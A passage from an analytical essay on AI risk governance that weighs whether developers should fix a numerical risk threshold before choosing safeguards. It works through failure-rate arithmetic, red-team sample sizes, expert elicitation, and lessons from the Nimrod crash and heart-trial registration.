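5. Record the process in a safety argument, and keep repeating it until the system is retired.

They say that regulators, users and developers have to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. In their short example, however, acceptance comes last. A model knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because its training data covers them, and there is too much data to remove all of that material. The developer trains the model on human feedback, then adds deliberative alignment, which teaches it to reason about written safety rules before answering. Finally, the risk owner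 accepts a different risk, that feedback training may have made the model more inclined to flatter its users. Nobody in the example sets a limit on the weapons risk before choosing the safeguards.

The example puts mitigations first, but the case for starting early doesn't depend on that order. It also applies to developers who set a threshold shortly before release. Suppose a developer filters its training data in January, finishes training in June, adopts a risk threshold in July and brings in a red team in August. The release assessment is threshold-first, because the developer set the threshold before seeing the red team's results. But the threshold came too late to influence the data filter, which the developer can't redo without training the model again. For the whole process to be threshold-first, the developer would have needed the threshold by January, when it could still derive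 requirements for the filter from it.

Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the assessment into stages, because decisions at one stage affect risks at another. They therefore criticise Hilton and colleagues for proposing a separate safety case for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. If each stage had its own limit, a model could stay within every limit and still carry more total risk than anyone had agreed to accept.

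A case written only at the end can also distort the writer's judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that having to write one makes researchers argue that their model is safe when they should be collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues consider this a fair criticism of the AI literature. They think a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, which keeps it from rubber-stamping a decision.

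Buhl and colleagues had already dealt with much of this in 2024. They call for a living document and want safety "embedded in the design of the system rather than tagged on at the end", so their process begins with a sketch during development. AISI's post likewise describes an engineering team consulting an evolving safety case while deciding whether to train a model to refuse certain requests. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge Buhl and colleagues' discussion but consider it brief, which seems right, since the 2024 paper uses deployment as its main example. The criticism that AI safety cases only justify a finished product applies much more to Clymer and colleagues, though even they want auditors to keep monitoring a system after release and withdraw its certification if the argument fails.

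### Hard standards

The two groups also disagree about what to do with a good safety argument. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn such arguments into hard standards, which are clear requirements that leave little to judgement. Their aviation example is a rule that a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within ten nautical miles with a specified reliability. For AI, they point to a policy under which Anthropic would take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. In their reconstruction, the policy rests on the argument that a model is likely safe if it can't replicate by itself, or if the developer has secured its weights and monitors its actions well enough.

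The first developer to make this argument assesses its mitigations before the standard exists, while later developers start with the standard already in place. The standard specifies which safeguards they need but not how much risk may remain, because the argument uses the word "likely" without putting a number on it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that hard standards are rigid and static, while safety cases are meant to change with the system. British regulators adopted safety cases as part of a goal-setting approach, in which the regulator sets the goals and companies decide how to meet them. Turning an argument from an earlier safety case into a rule takes that freedom away, and could force AI developers to keep a safeguard that attackers have already learned to defeat.

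This is a good objection to fixing the safeguards in advance, but a much weaker one to fixing the level of risk, since a goal-setting regulator has to set a goal. British nuclear operators choose their own safeguards under a risk ceiling set by someone else. Feakins and colleagues themselves would like AI to have an equivalent of safety integrity levels, and they count the lack of established standards from which to derive safety requirements among the biggest obstacles to AI safety cases.

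Clymer and colleagues' best defence is that they want each standard explicitly linked to its argument, so that if a new attack undermines the argument, the regulator can see which rule to revise. They are less careful about how far to use hard standards, asking for them "where appropriate" in one place and "to the greatest extent possible" in another. Buhl and colleagues suggest a more practical division, in which developers would use safety cases for the newest systems and regulators would write precise rules for older levels of capability once experience had shown which practices work. A regulator could also set rules early for the better-understood risks. This division would answer most of the complaint about rigidity, as long as regulators update the rules.

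### Naming an outcome without fixing a level

Feakins and colleagues end with a worked safety case whose top goal is "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". The claims beneath it are about controlling two hazardous events during development, at deployment and afterwards. The top goal names an outcome, as step 2 of Clymer and colleagues' method does, but sets no limit on the probability of that outcome.

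Naming the outcome early is still useful because the developer then knows what to test. Clymer and colleagues take the outcome "terrorists use the AI systems to develop a bioweapon", identify a likely route (asking a chatbot for detailed instructions), and propose a test, such as whether the model can answer more than half of a set of questions on the subject. That 50% is a capability threshold. A model that scores 60% has crossed it, but the developer can't tell from the score how likely an attack is, or what likelihood would require it to stop.

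Feakins and colleagues accept that some residual risk will always remain, so their goal, "does not lead to catastrophic impact", must mean that a catastrophe is unlikely enough, not that its probability is zero, which no amount of testing can establish. A reader has to look elsewhere to find out how unlikely it must be.

They suggest using ALARP to decide. They worry that even a negligible chance of human extinction would make the risk appear infinite, because the severity has no limit. Under ALARP, a risk owner could still deploy the system. But if the harm really were infinite, any reduction in its probability would be worth an infinite amount, and no finite cost could be disproportionate. The risk owner would have to put a finite value on the harm before using ALARP to decide. British nuclear regulators also combine ALARP with a ceiling on risk, which "does not lead to catastrophic impact"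 doesn't provide.

In the two 2024 papers, the illustrative limits are 0.1% per deployment (Clymer and colleagues) and one in ten million a year (Buhl and colleagues). If the deployment lasts a year and "catastrophe" means at least 1,000 deaths, as it does in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a model with an estimated risk of one in 100,000 would be 100 times below the first limit and 100 times above the second. A developer using either limit could still write "does not lead to catastrophic impact" at the top of its safety case.

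## How can a risk threshold be turned into requirements on mitigations?

To turn a risk threshold into requirements on safeguards, a developer models how an AI system could lead to harm, then calculates how often the safeguards can fail before the risk exceeds the threshold. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to estimate the inputs and to test whether the safeguards are that reliable.

### Direct and indirect use

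Koessler and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a risk threshold. In direct use, which is the norm in other industries, a developer follows the usual cycle of estimating the risk of a particular release, comparing it with the threshold and adding safeguards. Exceeding the threshold can have milder consequences than a ban, such as having to notify the developer's board or a regulator, or to run further evaluations with outside experts.

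In indirect use, a developer or regulator derives standing rules from the threshold and applies them to many releases. US nuclear regulators do this when they use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements. For frontier AI, the rules would be capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Koessler and colleagues' derivation comes to four steps:

1. Define the risk threshold.
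2. Build a risk model, which traces the routes from a system's capabilities to harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would cross the threshold without further safeguards.
4. Find the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold.

Both uses put the threshold first, but a developer that only uses its threshold directly finds out whether its safeguards are good enough after it has built them. The indirect method gives its engineers a target beforehand. Koessler and colleagues recommend mainly using the indirect method for now, because developers can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. They suggest adding direct comparisons in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date.

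The first step includes deciding which harms the threshold covers and over what period. American rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period might suit companies' planning, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

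The later steps require an estimate of how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was. A developer can set a capability threshold on that basis, but it can't calculate how good its safeguards need to be.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sets a threshold for marginal risk of 1 in 10,000 added attacks a year, counting only attacks that kill at least 100 people. It estimates that attackers make two attempts a year, and that the unprotected model would raise each attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, from 1% to 2%. Then:

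added attacks without safeguards = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year

required cut = 0.02 ÷ 0.0001 = 200-fold

highest tolerable failure rate = 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5% of attempts

The last line assumes that an attacker who gets past the safeguards receives all the help the unprotected model could give, and that everyone else receives none.

Nobody could check the threshold by waiting for attacks, since it allows one in 10,000 years, but a red team can check a failure rate of 0.5% with several hundred to a thousand tests. Process engineers similarly turn a tolerable accident rate into a safety integrity level for a shutdown system.

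The same figures give the capability threshold in step 3. With two attempts a year, a model reaches the risk threshold if it raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.005 percentage points. An experiment comparing people working with and without the model would need tens of millions of participants in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 1.005%. The developer must therefore use expert judgement to decide which test score corresponds to that increase.

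The required cut in risk also depends heavily on the number of attempts, which the developer can't control and may not know. Suppose the threshold stays at 1 in 10,000. With one attempt every two years, the safeguards need to cut the added risk only 50-fold and may fail in 2% of attempts. With eight attempts a year, they need to cut it 800-fold and may fail in only 0.125% of attempts. A filter that failed in 1% of attempts would fail half as often as allowed in the first case and eight times as often as allowed in the second.

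### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) bases a set of standing rules on this kind of calculation. It translates a "risk tolerance", its term for a risk threshold, into limits on two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get around them. Once a model reaches a limit on a key risk indicator, its safeguards must meet the matching limit on the key control indicator.

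Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60%, its developer must maintain a specified level of security against theft of the model to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

The invented example can be extended in the same way. Suppose experts judge how much a model would help an attacker according to the hardest laboratory-planning task it can do:

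| Hardest task the model can do | Added chance of success per attempt | Added attacks a year without safeguards | Safeguards may fail in at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 percentage points | 0.0001 | no limit |
| B | 0.1 percentage points | 0.002 | 5% of attempts |
| C | 1 percentage point | 0.02 | 0.5% of attempts |
| D | 5 percentage points | 0.1 | 0.1% of attempts |

The first column gives the risk indicator and the last gives the control indicator. The developer can fill in the whole table before it trains a model that can do task C and before it knows whether its filters will meet the 0.5% limit.

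Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the risk tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determine the third. If the best available safeguards fail in 2% of attempts, the developer can keep its threshold only by limiting itself to models that add at most 0.25 percentage points to an attacker's chances. They think developers will often be in this position because few safeguards exist against the most severe risks, which leaves capability as the main thing developers can adjust.

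A developer could also use the same equation to assess mitigations first. It would take as given the 2% failure rate and a model that can do task C, then solve for the risk, which comes to four additional attacks in 10,000 years. If it releases the model, it has in effect accepted that risk, which is four times the original threshold. Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers already set their risk tolerance implicitly, through their choice of mitigations, in a way most outsiders can't see.

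They want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Security against theft takes a long time to build, and a developer that waits until a release is near will face commercial pressure to compromise. Developers can predict roughly how capable the model will be from the computing power they plan to use, then measure its capabilities as training proceeds. If the safeguards can't meet the required limit, development has to stop until they can.

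Red teams may still find a risk that the model of harm left out. Campos and colleagues mention long context windows, which let a system learn dangerous material from documents a user supplies as well as from its training data. Suppose testers discover that, given the right documents, a model at level B helps attackers as much as one at level C. The developer would then tighten its requirement, lowering the limit on its safeguards from 5% to 0.5%, while keeping the threshold at 1 in 10,000.

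The weak point is the link between the two indicators. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), developers should use risk modelling to justify the claim that meeting the control limit keeps the residual risk low enough. Campos and colleagues concede that developers can't yet do this rigorously with existing methods. A rigorous justification is also much easier to imagine for some safeguards than others. A filter's failure rate, for example, can be used directly in the risk calculation. For models that might be dangerous without any human attacker, they suggest an indicator such as the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer, but nobody knows how much less likely a catastrophe would be if that figure rose from 40% to 60%.

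### Where the numbers come from

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, is the most detailed attempt to supply the missing estimates. The researchers first choose scenarios and break each into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. They estimate these factors for a world without AI, largely from historical records. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could do a given benchmark task. They repeat the question for roughly five tasks of increasing difficulty and interpolate between the answers. A developer could use this method to fill in the second column of the table. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried the approach on a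 smaller scale.

The experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. A simulation repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values, producing a distribution for the total risk.

Murray and colleagues also explain how to apply a threshold when the developer has modelled only some of the ways a harm could happen. The developer first works out how the modelled scenario relates to the broader category of risk and scales the threshold down accordingly. It then calculates the mitigation required and compares that with the measured performance of its safeguards. If the attack in the worked example made up only a fifth of the risk the threshold covers, its share of the threshold would be 1 in 50,000, and the safeguards would have to cut the added risk 1,000-fold instead of 200-fold.

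That fraction is itself a guess. Murray and colleagues combined standard lists of attackers, targets and methods to get 560 possible types of cyberattack. That was far too many to model, so they chose a representative few. They acknowledge that their selection favoured attacks that have been common in the past. Both the scenario and the estimate of that scenario's share could therefore miss a type of attack that only AI makes possible.

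*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of these attacks, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, each with a range and an explanation. Partly because this was so slow, the researchers also had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts.

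The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The difference may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts', but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold.

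The range of 0.5 to 8 attempts a year in the worked example is therefore realistic. If estimates of the added risk differ tenfold, so will estimates of how reliable the safeguards must be. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They see more immediate value in finding out where experts disagree and which stage of an attack is the bottleneck, so that defenders know where to concentrate.

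Cybersecurity is also a relatively favourable case, because there are plenty of past attacks to learn from. As a check on their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in one field. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted that expert estimates would work as well for AI risk in general, since few people understand both AI development and the relevant harm, and their time is expensive.

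The method has another gap that affects the requirement on safeguards. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the chance of success, although they expect a higher chance to attract more attackers. Suppose publicity around the model in the worked example leads two more groups a year to attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success without the model's help. They would add 0.02 successful attacks a year even if every safeguard held. That is 200 times the developer's threshold, and checking the safeguards against the 0.5% requirement would not reveal it.

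### How much testing is enough?

The original requirement allows a failure rate of 0.5%. If the red team makes 400 attempts to get dangerous help from the model and succeeds once, the failure rate is 0.25%, half the permitted level, which puts the added risk at 1 in 20,000 attacks a year.

However, one failure is very little evidence. If the true failure rate were about 1.2%, a red team would still see at most one failure in 400 tests about 5% of the time, which makes 1.2% the one-sided 95% upper bound. With a 1.2% failure rate, the model would add 2.4 attacks in 10,000 years, more than twice the threshold. The safeguards therefore pass only if the developer uses the point estimate rather than the upper bound.

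Even no failures in 400 tests wouldn't have been enough, because the upper bound would still be about 0.75%. To get the bound below 0.5%, the red team would need about 600 tests without a failure, or about 950 with one. If there were eight attempts a year instead of two, the red team would need about 2,400 tests without a failure.

So the developer should fix the number of tests in advance, along with the statistic it will compare with the limit.

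Previous experience can supplement a small sample. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which combine an initial belief with new evidence. Suppose similar filters have failed in 1% of attempts, and the developer gives that record the same weight as 400 tests. Adding the new test results gives the equivalent of five failures in 800 tests, or 0.63%, which exceeds the limit. A developer with a more optimistic view of earlier filters would meet the limit with the same test results, so developers should also record their initial beliefs before testing.

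Using the upper bound is one way to build in a safety margin. Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse. They cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Under this rule, safeguards in the worked example could fail in only 0.005% of attempts if attacks killed 1,000 people instead of 100. To show that, a red team would need to run around 60,000 tests without a failure. The developer might do better with two layers of safeguards, each failing 0.7% of the time, but only if the layers fail independently. A trick that gets the model to answer might well also get past a second model that checks its answers.

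Margins can also compound. If the developer takes a cautious value for the number of attempts, another for the model's help and a third for the failure rate, each with a 5% chance of being too low, all three will be too low only once in 8,000 times if they are independent. Combining them could produce a requirement that no safeguard can meet. Simulating the whole distribution, as Murray and colleagues do, lets the developer choose one margin for the total risk. But their simulation mainly reflects uncertainty about average values, and they warn that it probably underestimates the total when rare attacks do most of the damage, so a developer worried about a pandemic shouldn't rely much on a margin calculated this way.

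### From the red team to real attackers

These calculations treat the red team's 400 tests as a random sample of what attackers will do, which they aren't.

The first difficulty is deciding what to count. The 0.5% limit applies to a whole attempt at an attack, during which somebody might try to get past the safeguards many times. If each try had a 0.25% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 independent tries would have about a 22% chance of getting through at least once. The risk formula from Clymer and colleagues accounts for repeated tries by treating safeguards as a delay, so the red team measures how long people take to get past them. However, the formula needs an estimate of attackers' patience, which is also hard to get.

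Many of the tests may also repeat the same methods of attack. Suppose the 400 tests consisted of 20 methods, each tried 20 times, and one method got through. The developer has then sampled only 20 methods, so the upper bound on the share of methods that can get through is about 22%. Attackers will presumably concentrate on the methods that work.

If a published workaround gets past the safeguards every time, it can work for less than two days before the average failure rate for the year exceeds 0.5%, even if the safeguards never fail otherwise. If the repair took a month, the yearly average would be about 8%. For a safeguard like this, the time it takes to notice and repair a failure may matter more than the failure rate on the day of release, so the developer should also derive a limit on that time from its threshold.

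The testers' skill matters too. Campos and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into bringing out a model's dangerous abilities as an attacker would, and the same standard makes sense for tests of safeguards. Paid testers with two weeks and a bonus may be a fair stand-in for an amateur, but probably not for a state intelligence service. The developer can either test against stronger opponents or limit its claim to the attackers it has tested for. If it limits the claim, the rest of the threshold has to cover the risk from all other attackers.

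The developer can also keep measuring after release. Campos and colleagues suggest counting how many interactions get around the safeguards each month. This replaces the red team's guesses about attackers with observations, but the count includes only the breaches the developer detects. If the monitors catch half of them, a recorded failure rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, which is over the limit.

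## What are the reasons for settling the threshold first?

A developer that sets the threshold first may have to hold back a model it would otherwise have released. There are five main arguments for doing it anyway, and Koessler and colleagues make most of them. The strongest is that people who want to release a model will judge its risk too leniently once they know the results. The other four mainly support having a threshold at all, and are weaker reasons for setting it early.

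### Judging in hindsight

The argument about hindsight has four premises:

1. By the time a developer has tested its safeguards, it has spent a lot on the model and wants to release it.
2. People who want a particular answer tend to find reasons for it, often without noticing.
3. Test results don't determine how much risk is acceptable, so a developer with no written limit can choose a standard that fits its results.
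4. A developer that wrote down a limit beforehand, and can't change it, has lost that freedom.

The limit should therefore come before the results.

None of this requires dishonesty. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* lists seven common ways researchers respond when a trial finds no benefit, such as not publishing it or searching subgroups of participants for a better result. It treats these as rational responses to their incentives, not attempts to deceive.

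Some estimates have to come before the limit. Cyberattacks on infrastructure happen without AI, so a developer needs to know how common they are before deciding how large an increase to allow. Koessler and colleagues point out that the developer can still set the limit before estimating how much its own model would increase the attacks.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because AI developers write their own criteria and have sometimes rewritten them.

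### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical research offers some evidence on what happens when people can no longer choose a standard afterwards. Before about 2000, researchers running a large trial could measure several outcomes and decide later which to report as the main result. Since then, they have increasingly had to name the main outcome in a public registry.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared the two periods. They found 55 large trials that met their criteria, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and testing drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease.

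| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

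Kaplan and Irvin say this before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the fall. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused it. They found little support for one rival explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the Institute had become more involved in running the trials.

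The trials also changed in what they measured. According to Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the earlier trials and four of the later ones measured outcomes such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are often easier to improve than survival. Without those trials, the share showing a benefit still fell just as steeply. Among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

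Even if registration explains most of the fall, the evidence supports fixing what to measure in advance more directly than it supports fixing a threshold. Kaplan and Irvin applied the same test of statistical significance to all 55 trials, but in the later period researchers had to say in advance which outcome would be used to judge success. An AI developer could publish a limit of two expected deaths a year and still keep much the same freedom that the heart researchers lost, by deciding after testing which routes to harm count towards the limit.

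### The pressure moves to the estimate

The main reply to the hindsight argument is that a developer with a fixed limit will be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues accept that thresholds create this incentive, and note that a developer can use the uncertainty in the process to get the result it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

The developer with a limit of two added deaths a year, whose tests point to four, could meet the limit by changing one assumption. The estimate of four assumes ten attempted attacks a year. If the developer assumes five, the estimate falls to two and the assistant can ship. Nobody knows the true number of attempts, so either assumption is easy to defend. A heart researcher has much less room to adjust the result, because the number of patients who died is hard to dispute.

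It is still better for the pressure to fall on the risk estimate than on the limit. "Attackers will make five attempts a year" is a factual claim that an intelligence agency might have evidence against, whereas no evidence could refute "four deaths a year is acceptable". Fixing the limit means the developer has to defend the estimate, which outsiders can check more easily, as long as somebody outside the company sees the calculation.

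Koessler and colleagues suggest ways to make the estimate harder to manipulate. Regulators could verify it, or require a more diverse group of assessors that includes outsiders. A developer could also divide a biological attack into stages, such as acquiring the material and releasing the weapon, and ask different people about each. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily tell which answer would bring the total risk estimate below the threshold.

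Separating the stages doesn't remove a bias that all the assessors share. If a developer multiplies five probabilities that are each 20% too low, the result is about a third of the correct value.

### Estimates that nobody acts on

A developer could spend months estimating a risk and then release the model regardless of the result. Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold makes this less likely. A threshold connects the estimate to the release decision, because the developer has already said what it will do if the estimate is too high.

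Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about research on safety cases. He suspects that some people are designing tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's actions if the results indicated danger.

The argument works only if exceeding the threshold has a consequence. If thresholds only inform decisions, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for now, a developer that exceeded its limit might just have to notify its board. This would still be useful, since directors couldn't then say they hadn't known, but most of the benefit would come from the notification rule. A company could get much of the same benefit by requiring its board to review every estimate, high or low.

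If managers decide how to respond to a risk estimate only after seeing it, they can choose to do nothing.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes these figures from Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

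The executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The Ministry of Defence had contracted the work out to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The ministry accepted the result with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

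This is a good example of people judging safety with the answer already in mind, but the ministry did have a criterion, so it is weak evidence of what happens without one. The ministry graded hazards by likelihood and severity, and "tolerable" was one of the categories. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", among them H73, the risk of fire around a hot-air duct. The ministry's project team later classed H73 as tolerable, which the review found was wrong.

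According to a press report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Air Commodore George Baber told the inquest that the project team he had led graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable" at a meeting in 2004. He admitted that the grade should have been higher.

The assessors could pass the aircraft without relaxing the criterion because they underestimated the likelihood of a fire, and they seem to have done so mostly because they already believed the aircraft was safe. Stricter criteria might have caught H73 if they had made even an "improbable" fire intolerable, but they wouldn't have corrected that belief, which had a long history. FlightGlobal reported that an earlier military inquiry found the ministry had failed to fully recognise the risk from fuel leaks for about two decades. Stricter criteria also wouldn't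 have removed the cuts and organisational upheaval that the review blamed as well, which are described in a chapter reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*.

A rule for missing estimates would probably have helped more. If the ministry had treated every hazard as intolerable until somebody classified it, it couldn't have accepted a safety case with 30% of the hazards unclassified. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for any route to harm that it has identified but not assessed. The rule wouldn't give complete protection, since H73 was eventually classified, but wrongly.

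The Nimrod case shows that setting criteria in advance isn't enough, but it can't show that such criteria are useless, because hazards that engineers catch and fix don't lead to public inquiries.

### Looking for evidence of safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the task of writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or hopes to show. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe.

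Greenblatt objects to safety cases for AI for much the same reason. He prefers risk reports, in which a developer sets out the evidence of danger without having to conclude that the model is safe. But Joshua Clymer, who has written several safety-case papers, says thinking about safety cases has improved his understanding of AI risk, for instance by making him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen after release.

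Haddon-Cave also wanted to change the task. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he listed assuming safety from the start among the failings of safety cases, and recommended renaming them "risk cases". Clymer and his co-authors have since suggested that reviewers of frontier AI consider a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Their point about the history is fair, but it is a weak argument against asking a second team to make the opposite case.

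Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still uses safety cases, but it tells inspectors to expect a balanced account that openly explains weaknesses and uncertainties. Its guidance refers them to the Nimrod Review for examples of what can go wrong.

Setting a threshold first helps critics of a safety case. If the limit is two deaths a year, a red team can refute the case by showing that the risk is higher. Without a limit, the developer can agree with everything the red team found and reply that the remaining risk is acceptable. An early threshold does little to reduce confirmation bias in the person writing the case, who then looks for evidence that the risk is below the limit instead of evidence that the system is safe.

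### One limit for different risks

Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should use a common risk threshold so that they treat different risks consistently. A developer can measure very different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or economic damage. If it sets the same limit for each, it will put more effort into the risks that are furthest above the limit. With capability thresholds, it might set one for hacking and another for biology that both look strict, without noticing that one permits 50 times as many expected deaths as the other.

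Koessler and colleagues concede that the developer could get this benefit from the estimates alone. If it estimates that biological misuse would cause four expected deaths a year and cyberattacks one, it can see which risk is larger without setting a limit for either.

Applying the same limit to every risk can even lead a developer to spend its safety budget where it prevents fewer deaths. Suppose the limit is two expected deaths a year for each risk, and the estimates are three for biological attacks and two for cyberattacks. The developer can afford to prevent either one death a year from biological attacks or 1.5 from cyberattacks. To meet the limit, it must spend the budget on biological attacks, which leaves a total of four expected deaths a year. Spending it on cyberattacks would leave 3.5.

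Accepting the higher total can be reasonable. People may think it unfair to leave one group exposed to a large risk just because protecting another is cheaper. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, so regulators don't always want the same limit for everybody.

The argument also gives little reason to set the limit before testing, because a developer could apply a common limit afterwards. Setting it early mainly prevents the developer from judging each risk separately as results arrive. A developer that judged risks separately might accept four deaths a year from biological misuse in March and insist on fewer than one from hacking in June, without deciding that the two risks deserved different standards.

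### Leaving the choice of safeguards open

The objection to hard standards was that rules requiring particular safeguards can become outdated. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on risk avoids this problem, because companies can choose how to meet it and have a reason to develop cheaper or more effective safeguards. Since AI is changing quickly, regulators should prefer limits on risk to rules about particular safeguards.

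One reason to set the threshold early is that engineers can look for a better way to meet a target only if they know what it is.

Enforcing a risk threshold is more work for a regulator than checking whether a company has installed a required filter, which is fairly simple. The regulator has to go through the company's risk estimates case by case, and Koessler and colleagues think it may have to produce estimates of its own. A regulator without the staff to do this might get better results from a crude rule about safeguards that it can enforce.

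As in older industries, a company that has met its risk limit has little reason to reduce risk further. A developer might use a better filter to cut costs or release a more capable model, and leave the risk unchanged.

British nuclear regulation sets numerical limits and lets operators choose their safeguards, but it doesn't rely on the numbers alone. Operators must show that they have "practically eliminated" accidents that could cause a large or early release of radioactivity. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors not to accept that claim just because the calculated probability is low enough. The operator must also properly support its claims about the equipment and people meant to prevent the accident. An AI regulator could similarly set a limit on risk and still ask why each safeguard should be expected to work.

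### A judgement about values

Finally, releasing a model may endanger people who never agreed to it and who gain little from it. How much danger is acceptable depends partly on questions such as how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues, like Campos and colleagues, observe that developers already answer these questions implicitly. Red-teamers and engineers have no special authority on them, and readers may not notice that a technical report contains an answer. Somebody should therefore make the judgement openly, as a separate decision, before the technical assessment begins.

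The limits in other industries show how far such judgements can differ. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report these yearly likelihoods from a survey of existing thresholds:

| Authority and activity | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Commission, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

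The Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter. Some of the difference may come from the activities themselves, since a country might tolerate more risk from one it would find harder to give up. But the Swiss authority could not find out whether its limit was right by testing a tunnel.

A developer can't completely separate value judgements from technical work. A model might pass if the developer compares the best estimate of its risk with the limit, but fail if the developer uses a cautious upper bound. Choosing between the two means judging how much caution the developer owes other people, so whoever sets the limit should also make this choice. Otherwise, the technical staff will make part of the value judgement.

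The premises also don't quite establish that the judgement has to come first. A public body could read the test results, consider what further safeguards would cost, and then decide openly whether to accept the risk. Some people would reasonably want that information before committing to a threshold.

Koessler and colleagues argue for starting early because people will disagree about these questions and will need time to work through the disagreement. A debate that begins when a finished model is waiting for release is likely to be short, and the company that wants to release it will probably have the most influence over the outcome.

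## What are the reasons against settling the threshold first?

Much of the criticism of early thresholds comes from people who have worked with them, especially in Norway's offshore oil industry. None of the arguments, including those specific to AI, rules out every criterion set in advance. Some apply to any limit on risk alone, while others apply only to numerical limits or to limits that cannot be revised.

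### People choose options

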